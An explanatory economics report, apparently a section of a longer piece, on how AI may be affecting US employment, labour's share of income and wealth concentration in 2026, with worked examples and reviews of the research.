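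Industries that use AI heavily also differ from others in ways that can affect employment. Adoption is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, many of which expanded quickly during the pandemic. Health care and social assistance, where much of the work is hands-on, added 519,000 of the 885,000 jobs that the United States gained in the year to October 2026. An ageing population needs more care whether or not software companies use AI, and the growth in care jobs makes industries that use AI heavily look worse by comparison. Causation could also run in reverse, if firms with poor sales adopt AI to cut costs.

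The pattern also has large exceptions. Employment grew by 1.9% in legal services and by 2.5% in management and technical consulting over the same year, although both industries do a lot of reading and writing that AI can help with. Insurers' employment fell by 3%. If AI explains the losses in insurance, something else, such as stronger demand or different ways of using the software, must explain why law firms and consultancies have grown.

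The gap in unemployment between young technology workers and all technology workers has also fluctuated. In June, Goldman found that the gap had just closed, although across industries there was a slight link between AI adoption and unemployment among people under 30. By December, unemployment was again higher among young technology workers. Brookings finds that the mix of occupations in the whole economy has not been changing faster since ChatGPT's release. The pace has been similar to that after commercial computers arrived in the 1980s and the commercial internet in the 1990s.

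### Construction jobs linked to data centres

AI is also creating work, at least for now. Goldman estimates that employment in construction trades that benefit from data centres has risen by 319,000 jobs more than the broader construction trend since 2022. These trades include electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and builders of utilities and commercial property.

Goldman's figure of 319,000 workers on data-centre sites is an estimate, not a head count. It can rise when contractors hire more people for data centres, but also when other building work declines and lowers the trend. The estimate rose by 107,000 between Goldman's reports of late May and early December. In the year to October, contractors in nonresidential specialty trades, such as wiring and plumbing for offices and factories, added 101,000 jobs, while their residential counterparts lost 36,000. Some of the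 increase may therefore reflect weak house-building.

The estimate also doesn't measure how many fewer jobs there would be without AI. Electricians are in short supply, according to reports Wolf Street mentions, so some of those now wiring data centres would otherwise be working on hospitals or factories. In those cases, AI would have changed what they build without adding jobs.

Most of these jobs end when the building is finished. The American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, expects the data-centre boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs running the sites, Lichtenberg reports. The construction figure is more than half of all current construction employment, so it is presumably a total across many projects and several years. Even so, the gap suggests that finished data centres need few workers.

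Subtracting the 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from the 319,000 construction jobs would not give AI's net effect, because the two figures measure different things. Subtracting Goldman's monthly drag from the construction jobs could count those jobs twice. The gains and losses also affect different people, since a laid-off graphic designer can't quickly become an electrician.

The building boom makes the current job market look healthier than it otherwise would. In November 2026, when total payrolls fell by 6,000, nonresidential specialty contractors added 8,800 jobs. If companies stop building, construction employment could fall because of the drop in AI investment, even though software hasn't taken over any construction work.

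### The limits of official payroll data

The Bureau's payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with 622,000 workplaces. It collects data on employment, hours and pay, but not on AI use, so researchers have to add adoption rates or exposure scores from other sources. These usually give one average for a whole industry, which hides the differences between firms.

The Bureau assigns each workplace to an industry by its main activity. An Amazon warehouse counts as warehousing, not retail. If a bank hires 50 programmers away from a software contractor, computer systems design loses 50 jobs and banking gains 50, even though the same people may be writing the same code.

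Wolf Street thinks many workers have left the information sector in this way, but gives no figures. CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 technology companies cut staff while the number of people in technology occupations rose. CompTIA is a trade association with an interest in good news about technology careers, but Crane and Soto also found that the number of programmers is still growing.

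Small effects are also hard to detect in a sample. The Bureau's margin of error for the monthly change in total employment is plus or minus 122,000 jobs, eleven times Goldman's estimated drag. That margin is a 90% interval, so sampling error alone would exceed it in about one month in ten. Estimates for a single industry have margins of fewer jobs, but they come from fewer workplaces and are less precise relative to the industry's size.

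Revisions to the job figures can be larger than the effect researchers are looking for. The Bureau first estimated that the United States lost 105,000 jobs in October 2025, then revised the loss to 173,000, and now puts it at 140,000. Once a year it also corrects the survey against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employees. Over the past decade this correction has averaged 0.2% of employment, up or down. At current employment, that is about 320,000 jobs, or nearly two and a half years of the drag Goldman estimates.

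The software figures have changed in the same way. In the version that GuruFocus reproduces, computer systems design had 2,431,200 jobs in June 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026) later gave 2,399,900 for the same month. The revision lowered the count by 31,300 jobs, more than the industry lost in the year to October 2026.

New firms are especially hard to count because the survey takes time to include them. Until it does, the Bureau estimates their jobs with a model based on the previous five years. If AI made it easier to start a software company with three employees, or put small agencies out of business faster than usual, the monthly figures could miss the change until the annual correction. A programmer who becomes a freelancer after a layoff usually drops out of the payroll figures because the survey excludes most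 self-employed people.

### Evidence that would allow firmer attribution

The most useful improvement would be to link each workplace's AI use to records of the people who work there. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI, and unemployment insurance records already show who works for whom. The AI survey would also need to record when a firm began using AI and for which tasks, and the employment records would need to include occupations. Researchers could then check whether insurers employ fewer claims clerks after adopting AI claims software. They could also follow the clerks into their next jobs, which would solve the problem of movers in the worked example.

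An experiment could remove the bias that arises when growing firms adopt AI first, which better records alone would not do. Chandar describes one in which subscriptions are offered at random. A company could also run its own, for example by introducing new software in 20 of its 40 call centres, chosen at random, a year before the others. But that would measure only the effect inside the company, not the jobs gained or lost at its competitors.

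Where experiments are impossible, researchers could use the fact that AI became good at translation, illustration and programming at different times. If hiring in each occupation fell soon after AI could do its main tasks, and not before, a single shock such as the pandemic or a tax change would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need to set the dates before looking at the hiring data, since it is easy to find a suitable breakthrough after seeing when the jobs disappeared.

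Researchers also need data to test the rival explanations. Companies' foreign headcount by occupation would help to measure offshoring. Researchers can test the tax explanation by checking whether firms with high research spending recovered more than others after Congress changed the law in 2025. Brookings also urges researchers to publish their exposure measures so that others can repeat the analysis. This matters because existing measures differ on which occupations are most exposed.

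Researchers could capture AI's wider effects by comparing whole local labour markets, as they did for industrial robots. Such a study would include displaced workers who found other jobs in the same area, as well as shops that lost customers. But robots were concentrated in car-making towns, whereas many jobs highly exposed to AI, such as office administration, are spread fairly evenly across the country, according to Brookings. Because exposure differs so little between places, a local comparison would need very precise employment data to detect an effect.

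## Why has labour's share of income fallen?

Workers' share of nonfarm business output in the United States fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of income.

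The US economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth about $330 billion, or roughly $2,000 per job.

### Why the two figures differ

The two measures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently.

| | Nonfarm business measure | Whole-economy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
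| Counted as labour income | Employees' pay and benefits, plus estimated pay for the self-employed | Employees' pay and benefits only |
| Government, nonprofits, farms and housing | Left out | Included |
| Depreciation and taxes on production | Part of the total | Part of the total |

Housing lowers the whole-economy figure, because the rental value of homes counts as income in the accounts although almost nobody works to produce it. Leaving out the self-employed lowers the figure further. Government raises it, because most of the income government generates is staff pay.

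The whole-economy figure uses data from the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that profits from current production rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. Together, these increases equal about 1.8% of the economy's annual income.

Both measures are subject to revision. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the nonfarm business share in the first quarter of 2026, but figures published in August imply 53.7%. Gross domestic income should equal gross domestic product (GDP), because all spending on output is income for someone, but statisticians estimate the two from different sources. In the Federal Reserve's national income table, the gap between them widened from $147 billion to $389 billion within half a year in 2025. The larger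 gap can change a 50% labour share by 0.6 percentage points, depending on which total is used to calculate it.

### Self-employment, depreciation and software

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the decline in the published labour share up to that time to the way statisticians estimated self-employed pay. Statisticians have to estimate it because a self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record shows the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). If the plumber makes $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees average $40 an hour, $80,000 counts as labour income and $10,000 as capital income.

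The labour share is also hard to measure when people own and run an incorporated business, because they can take their income as salary or as profit. US tax rules have often favoured profit since the 1980s, and a dentist who switches from salary to profit lowers the measured labour share even if their work and total income stay the same. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this relabelling.

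Both official measures include depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, in total income, so labour's share can fall because equipment wears out faster. Suppose the invented insurance company, which pays its staff $6 million out of an income of $10 million, spends $1 million a year replacing old equipment. The staff receive 60% of gross income but 67% of the $9 million that remains after depreciation. The company then switches to servers that wear out faster, and its income rises by $600,000, all of which it spends on replacing them. Labour's share of gross income drops to 57%, but its share of net income is still 67% and the owners are no better off. Investment in AI could have the same effect, since the chips in data centres need replacing every few years.

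How software is counted has a larger effect on the long-run trend. US statisticians used to count most software as a running cost, like electricity. They began to treat it as investment in 1999, did the same for research and development in 2013, and revised earlier years to match. Suppose $1 million of the insurer's wage bill goes to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If that software is a running cost, income is $10 million and labour's share is 60%. If it is an investment, it counts as something the company has produced, so income is $11 million. The extra million is counted as the owners' income, and labour's share is 55%.

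Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that the long-run decline in the US labour share disappears when software, research and other intellectual property are not counted as capital. There are good reasons to count software as capital, because it lasts for years and its owner receives the income it brings in. The result is therefore better evidence that the decline comes from growing investment in intellectual property than that the decline is an illusion.

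### The arithmetic of pay and productivity

Labour's share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. Both have to be measured in the prices of what businesses produce:

- Labour share = total pay ÷ value of output
- Labour share = (hourly pay ÷ output price) ÷ output per hour

The August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics has the numbers needed to work through two recent years.

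| Nonfarm business | Year to second quarter of 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.1% | +2.2% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +4.1% | +3.7% |
| Output prices | +1.9% | +4.9% |
| Hourly pay in output prices | +2.2% | −1.1% |
| Labour share | +0.1% | −3.3% |

In the second of these years, pay rose by 3.7% and output prices by 4.9%, so an hour's pay would buy 1.1% less of what businesses produce (1.037 ÷ 1.049 = 0.989). Output per hour rose by 2.2%. Dividing 0.989 by 1.022 gives 0.967, a fall of 3.3%, which took the share from about 54.7% to 52.9%. (A later revision lowered the second figure to 52.8%.)

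Productivity grew at almost the same rate in both years, so it can't explain why the share held steady in one and fell sharply in the other. The main difference was in prices. If output prices had risen by 1.9% again, with the same growth in pay and productivity, the share would have dropped by about 0.2 points instead of 1.8. (Pay might also have grown more slowly with lower inflation, so this probably exaggerates the role of prices.)

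Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, mentions oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer. This probably explains some of the fall in labour's share, because higher oil prices raise the value of American output and oil producers' profits well before they affect wages. Any part of the fall caused by a temporary jump in prices should reverse when oil prices drop or wages catch up.

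A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower living standards. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly pay fell by only 0.1% over the year, because consumer prices rose more slowly than the prices of what businesses produce. Popular charts of a "gap" between pay and productivity often adjust pay for consumer prices and output for producer prices, so the gap can widen even when labour's share is constant.

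Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. For most of the post-war period, pay kept up with productivity and labour's share was stable.

The share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labour costs, which are hourly pay divided by output per hour, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Prices across the whole economy rose at an annual rate of about 1.8%. If business prices rose at the same rate, labour's share fell by another 0.3 percentage points.

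### When and where the decline happened

Labour's share of nonfarm business output stayed near 63% through the late twentieth century, then began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. It dropped particularly sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, steadied in the 2010s, and fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 points below its earlier level. These figures come from Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

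They asked whether the latest decline was different from earlier ones. Before 2000, labour's share usually rose in a recession, because firms' sales fell faster than their payrolls, then declined during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Since 2020 it has behaved more like it did before 2000, jumping, declining modestly and then levelling off. If that pattern holds, the share might recover if the expansion lasts long enough.

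The economists also separated changes within industries from shifts between them. Suppose health care pays 70% of its income to workers, manufacturing pays 50%, and the two are the same size, so the combined share is 60%. The combined share can fall to 58% through a change within industries, if each pays workers two percentage points less, or through a shift between them, if manufacturing grows to 60% of total income while neither industry changes the share it pays to workers.

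Liberty Street Economics applied this method to 14 broad sectors for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three periods, the decline came entirely from changes within industries. The pandemic moved business between sectors, but most of that shift soon reversed. The growth of industries with a low labour share is therefore a poor explanation for the national decline.

The method has limits. It uses only 14 sectors, so it counts shifts between firms in the same sector, such as customers leaving small shops for a national chain, as changes within an industry. It also leaves out benefits such as health insurance. More importantly for AI, it stops in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes imply that labour's share was still 54.2% at the end of 2025, so 1.3 points of the fall to 52.9% came in the first half of 2026.

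### Other rich countries

Other countries have had the same decline on some measures but not on others. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that labour's share of corporate income fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, with a downward trend in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data. But national accounts differ in whether they include housing and self-employed people in the corporate sector. After correcting for this, *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) found that the share had fallen in the United States but stayed fairly stable in most other advanced economies.

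If they are right, a technology that every rich country adopted does not fully explain the American decline. German factories installed more robots per worker than American ones. The cause would then have to be more specific to the United States, or interact with American institutions, such as weaker unions.

### Automation and cheaper machines

In the task model, a firm that automates pays a smaller share of its income to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, after 1987, new tasks restored much less work than automation displaced. Their estimate fits the model, but it isn't independent evidence that automation lowered labour's share, because they inferred the displacement from falls in that share.

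Studies that use direct data on machines are more useful. In the French study of robots, labour's share fell by about four percentage points at manufacturers that adopted them, relative to other firms. Output at these firms grew by roughly 20% while hours grew by 11% and hourly pay barely changed, so total pay grew more slowly than output, as the theory predicts. But few of the manufacturers bought robots, and the study covers only one sector. It shows that automation can lower labour's share at a firm, but not how much of a national decline automation caused.

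Capital goods became cheaper as computers improved, and Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated that this accounts for about half of the worldwide decline in labour's share. Their result depends on their estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 1.25. If it is below 1, as Oberfield and Raval found, cheaper capital goods would have raised labour's share. The explanation also fits the timing poorly in the United States, where computer prices fell especially fast in the 1990s but labour's share didn't begin its long decline until the 2000s.

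### Superstar firms and markups

Labour's share of national income can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Suppose two retailers have equal income, and one pays 70% of it to workers while the other pays 50%. Labour's share of their combined income is 60%. If the second retailer grows until it earns 70% of that combined income, labour's share drops to 56%.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used US census data going back to 1982 and found that labour's share fell most in industries where a few large firms gained sales. Most of the decline came from business moving to firms with low labour shares, and the average firm's share changed much less. *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2021) found that labour's share of US manufacturing income fell by about 20 percentage points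 between 1967 and 2012, even though it rose by about three points at the typical plant.

This is good evidence of where the decline occurred, but not of why such firms grew. They may have had better software, more automation, cheaper foreign suppliers or more power over prices. The French firms that bought robots were also mostly large and growing, so the superstar and automation explanations may partly describe the same events.

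A firm's power over prices is reflected in its markup, the amount by which its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average US markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If nothing else had changed, this rise would have cut labour's share by a quarter (1.21 ÷ 1.61 = 0.75), from 63% to about 47%. The actual share was well above 50% in 2016, so either the estimate is too high or something else offset much of the effect.

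One possibility is that firms now spend more on marketing and management, which the calculation treats as overheads instead of production costs. The economist James Traina found that markups rose only modestly once he included those expenses. Employees do much of that work, so a wide margin over production costs can pay for salaries as well as profits.

### Trade and bargaining power

Trade can lower labour's share if American firms move the labour-intensive stages of production abroad and keep the design, brands and patents at home. Elsby and colleagues found that the payroll share fell more in industries where exposure to imports rose more. If that relationship held across the whole economy, it would account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point decline over about 25 years. The estimate is based on a correlation across industries, and many industries facing foreign competition were also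 automating. Trade is a less convincing explanation for the latest fall, because labour's share kept falling after the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

Workers may also have become less able to claim part of their employers' profits. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) estimated how much more workers earned than they could expect elsewhere because they belonged to a union or worked for a large or highly profitable firm. This extra pay fell from about 12% of net income in the nonfinancial corporate sector in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, roughly enough to explain the whole fall in labour's share of the sector's income. Such pay is hard to measure because workers at high-paying firms may have skills that don't appear in the data.

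Their explanation fits some recent facts. According to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the labour shortages of the pandemic. When firms hire few people, a worker's threat to leave for another job carries less weight. Axios also quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that nonfinancial companies' rate of return on capital was unusually high in early 2026 and had shifted upwards since the pandemic.

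Feroli's finding helps narrow the possible causes. If firms had simply replaced workers with cheap machines in competitive markets, competitors would have bought the same machines and cut their prices, and the return on each dollar of capital should eventually have gone back to normal. A return that stays high for years points to markups or weak bargaining power, though part of it could reflect software and brands that the accounts undervalue. The shift also dates from the pandemic, too early for generative AI to have started it.

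Added together, these estimates would account for several times the actual decline. They cover different years, sectors and countries, and researchers each test the cause they favour against much the same trend. The causes also overlap. A large manufacturer that automates its plants, imports its parts and faces no union could count as evidence for four of them. The evidence that several causes contributed is stronger than the evidence for how much each one contributed.

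### How much could AI have contributed?

Most of the decline came before generative AI could have had any effect. Labour's share fell from around 63% in the late twentieth century to about 54.7% in 2024, which is roughly four fifths of the total fall. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the record low to a decade of ordinary automation, cost control and capital spending. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), however, lists AI's early effects among several possible reasons why output has been growing faster than hours worked.

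The economist Joel Prakken expects AI to lower labour's share and has looked for signs of it. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he calls a decline in the share the "surefire marker" for the adoption of AI agents, software that carries out whole tasks by itself. He argues that agents are rapidly getting cheaper and can replace people almost perfectly in some occupations, which pushes the elasticity of substitution above 1.

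Prakken found no such decline between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026 after he corrected the official measure for taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes customs duties and other taxes on production in the value of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Suppose businesses produce $100 of output and pay workers $55. A new tariff then adds $1 to prices, and the government collects that $1. Output is now worth $101 and labour's share drops from 55% to 54.5%, although pay and profits haven't changed. US customs duties have risen steeply, so the official series exaggerates the shift from workers to owners.

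The correction is sound in principle, but Prakken's data end just before the largest drop. Labour's share fell by 0.8 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, while profits rose by $384 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP. That quarter's fall therefore looks like a real shift of income from workers to owners. It doesn't show that AI caused the shift, because labour's share also responds to oil prices, markups and bargaining power, which makes it a less surefire marker than Prakken suggests.

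By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered labour's share by about 1.2 points by replacing or speeding up work. This is based on the tracker that Nordqvist reported, which estimated that generative AI saved time equal to 2.2% of US work hours in May 2026. It assumes that employers turned all of that time into extra output and that none of the gain went into higher pay or lower prices. The true effect is probably much smaller, since about nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. The 1.2 points would also have built up since 2022, whereas labour's share fell by 1.8 points in a single year.

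AI can also lower labour's share through the profits of the companies that sell it. If chip designers and cloud-computing firms earned an extra $330 billion a year in the United States, labour's share of the whole economy's income would fall by about half a percentage point, even if AI had not taken over any tasks. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion in 2023. Buying an imported server doesn't change GDP, because the increase in investment is offset by an equal increase in imports. But the profit an American firm makes from designing the server's chips or renting it out is part of GDP.

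### What would show an effect of AI

The clearest sign that AI is reducing labour's share would be a fall in that share at firms that use AI, starting after they adopt it and exceeding any decline already under way. Researchers would need each firm's payroll and value added, not only its headcount, because the effect of higher output per worker on labour's share depends on wages. With the 4% rise in output per worker found in the European study, a firm that paid workers 60% of its income before adopting AI would pay them 57.7% if wages stayed the same, but still 60% if wages also rose by 4%.

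Comparisons within firms would miss any effect from customers moving between firms. Daco expects AI to favour large companies at first, as railways and the early internet did. If AI helps firms that already have low labour shares win customers from other firms, the national labour share would fall even if no individual firm's share did. Researchers would therefore also have to test whether early adopters had low labour shares to begin with and then gained sales.

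If AI were replacing office workers, labour's share should fall most in industries such as insurance and accounting, and little in restaurants or construction. A comparison of industries to test this should separate those that use AI from those that sell it, because otherwise chip designers' profits will be mistaken for savings on office staff. It should also leave out oil and gas, at least for 2026, and subtract taxes from output, as Prakken did.

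The published figures are weak evidence of such a pattern. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output rose by 3.5% in manufacturing but by only 1.4% in nonfarm business as a whole, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They must therefore have grown more slowly outside manufacturing, where most office work takes place. But manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since late 2019, so the difference probably began before AI was in wide use. The two output series also use different methods, and labour's share depends on each sector's prices as well as its unit labour costs.

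None of these 2026 analyses isolates an effect of AI on labour's share. Liberty Street Economics found little reason to expect the post-pandemic decline to develop differently from earlier ones, but it did not compare industries by their use of AI. Axios reports that some researchers believe AI is already squeezing workers' pay. Testing this will require 2026 industry accounts, which can show whether the sudden drop in labour's share in the first half of the year was concentrated among heavy users of AI or among companies that benefited from higher prices.

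## Is AI concentrating wealth?

The effect of a falling labour share on inequality depends on who owns the capital. In the United States, the owners are mostly rich. The top 1% of households held 32.5% of household net worth in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). That is the highest share since the accounts began in 1989.

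| Group | Net worth, 1989 | Net worth, mid-2026 | Company stock and mutual funds, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 22.8% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | 38.0% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 35.7% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom half | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The top 1%'s 1989 share comes from Duren's report in The Independent, and the 1989 figures for the two middle groups were calculated by subtraction. The stock figures come from *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) and *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026), which puts the top 10%'s holdings at 88%. These figures exclude stock in retirement accounts, which is probably spread more widely.

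The top 10% held 69% of net worth in mid-2026, up from 61% in 1989. Most of the top 1%'s gain came from the 40% below the top 10%, the homeowners and pension savers in the upper middle, whose share fell by seven points. The bottom half's share was already small in 1989, so it could not fall by much.

### Before and after ChatGPT

At the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the top 1% held 29.7% of net worth, according to *Share of Total Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. That figure dates from March 2024 and may have been revised since. About 70% of the rise since 1989 had happened by the end of 2022, before generative AI could have contributed. But the share has since risen about four times as fast, by 0.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.2.

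Measuring from the end of 2022 makes the increase look sharper because share prices had slumped that year. Households' stock holdings lost $7.8 trillion in the second quarter alone, so some of the later increase was a recovery. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), wealth inequality levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose again, mainly because of three years of strong stock-market gains.

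The top 0.1% have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the rest of the top 1% gained 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) reports that about $10 trillion of the top 0.1%'s $14.5 trillion gain came from stocks and mutual funds. It dates the start of the divergence between the two groups to 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it.

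The bottom half's share has been less steady. It peaked at 4.1% in 1992. These households' wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes, so their share fell sharply after the housing crash, to 0.4% in 2011 according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. It recovered to 2.7% in 2022 and has since slipped to 2.3%. In dollars, their wealth still grew 7% in the year to mid-2026, from $4.00 trillion to $4.28 trillion, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. Their average wealth is now only a little over $60,000 per household, compared with more than $200 million in the top 0.1%.

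### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody keeps a register of who owns what in the United States, so every figure for the richest households' share of wealth is an estimate. The Federal Reserve starts with national totals for each kind of asset and debt, then divides them between groups using a household survey it runs every three years. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff interpolate between surveys and forecast each group's holdings for the quarters after the latest one.

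The wealth shares for the period since ChatGPT's release probably still rest on who owned what in 2022, because the Federal Reserve published the latest ones, for mid-2026, in September and the results of its 2025 survey, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, in October. If rich families have sold their technology stocks to pension savers since 2022, the accounts would not yet show it. The rise in the top share since 2022 is best read as an estimate of how higher asset prices would have changed that share if ownership had stayed as it was in 2022.

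Most tax returns list the income from wealth, not the wealth itself, so *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2016) estimated people's wealth from that income. For example, if Americans owned $100 billion of bonds and received $2 billion of interest, the average return would be 2%, so each person's interest would be multiplied by 50 to estimate their bonds. Someone with $1 million of interest would be counted as owning $50 million of bonds. By this method, the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from about 7% in the late 1970s to 22% in 2012.

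Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023), in *Top Wealth in America*, objected that the rich earn higher returns than other people, partly because they hold riskier bonds. If the person in the example earns 5%, the interest should be multiplied by 20, and the bonds are worth only $20 million. Allowing for these differences lowered their estimate of the top 0.1%'s share of wealth in the mid-2010s from about 20% to about 15%. They still found that wealth was very concentrated and had become substantially more so since 1980, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the increase.

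A bigger disagreement is over what counts as wealth. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin include the value of future Social Security pensions, which the usual measures leave out, and find that the share of wealth held by the richest hardly changed between 1989 and 2019. But families can't sell or bequeath those pensions, and part of the increase in the pensions' estimated value came from falling interest rates, which make future income worth more today. Interest rates have since risen a lot, so counting pensions would probably offset less of the recent increase in that share.

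The best-known dispute about inequality concerns income, which people often confuse with wealth. Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated that the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income had roughly doubled since 1980. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, found a much smaller rise, and little change since the 1960s after taxes and government benefits. One reason is that they assign less of the income hidden from tax authorities to the top 1%. Even if they are right, wealth could have become more concentrated, because national income doesn't include increases in the value of unsold shares.

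None of these tax-based studies covers the AI boom. *The Distributional Financial Accounts*, the paper on the Federal Reserve's method, notes that alternative measures usually arrive several years late, while the Federal Reserve's come out about 11 weeks after each quarter.

### Profits, returns, share prices and founders' stakes

AI could raise the top 1%'s share of wealth by increasing profits. If one percentage point of national income (about $330 billion a year) shifted from workers to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the top 1% would receive about $168 billion. They already own about $60 trillion, so even if they saved every dollar, their share of wealth would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points in a year.

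However, share prices can rise before the profits arrive. If investors expected an extra $330 billion a year permanently and paid 25 times annual profits for a company, shares would immediately be worth about $8 trillion more, raising the top 1%'s share of wealth by about 0.8 percentage points. Both calculations ignore taxes and foreign shareholders, so they are on the high side. Share prices can also rise on expectations that never come true.

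Higher returns on existing wealth concentrate it more slowly. If firms want more machines and buildings than savers are willing to finance, people with money to lend or invest earn more on it each year, and large fortunes grow faster. A jump in share prices, by contrast, enriches people who already own the shares. Someone who buys them after the price has doubled receives half as much profit per dollar invested.

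Founders and early investors can become rich without receiving any profits. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a private AI company worth $10 billion. Investors then buy new shares equal to 5% of the company, at a price that values the whole company at $100 billion. The founder's stake shrinks to 9.5%, but its value rises from $1 billion to $9.5 billion.

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* includes such stakes in principle, since it counts privately held corporations as corporate equities, but their value is hard to estimate because the shares seldom change hands. A few fortunes are large enough to affect the national figures. CBS News put Elon Musk's net worth at $668 billion in January 2026, nearly 0.4% of all American household wealth, though only part of it is related to AI. Most people in the top 0.1% are not technology founders. Ensign and Lahart liken the typical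 member to the owner of several car dealerships or an heir living on investments.

### What share prices alone can do

Suppose American households own $100 of wealth, with $35 of it in company stock, which is about the actual proportion. The top 1% own $32.50 of the total, including $17.80 of the stock. If all share prices rise by 20% and nobody saves, spends, buys or sells anything, total wealth rises by $7 to $107. The top 1% gain $3.56, which takes them to $36.06 and raises their share of the total from 32.5% to 33.7%.

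| Change in share prices | Top 1%'s share of wealth | Bottom half's share |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 33.7% | 2.2% |
| None | 32.5% | 2.3% |
| −20% | 31.1% | 2.4% |
| −38% | 29.7% | 2.6% |

A 38% fall in share prices would therefore undo the whole increase since the end of 2022. Stocks have fallen further before, for example in 2007–2009.

The second quarter of 2026 resembled the first row. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that household stock holdings, including those in some retirement plans, rose from $63 trillion to $74 trillion. This accounted for most of a $12.8 trillion gain in household wealth, the largest in any quarter on record. The top 1%'s share of financial assets rose from 35.7% to 36.5% that quarter, about as much as in the previous three quarters combined, according to FRED's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

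Prices can have this effect because stock ownership was already so unequal. In FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the share held by the next 40% of households fell from 21.2% in 2002 to 11.0% in 2019, then rose slightly to 11.6% by early 2026. If these households still owned a fifth of the stock, the AI boom would have changed the distribution of wealth much less.

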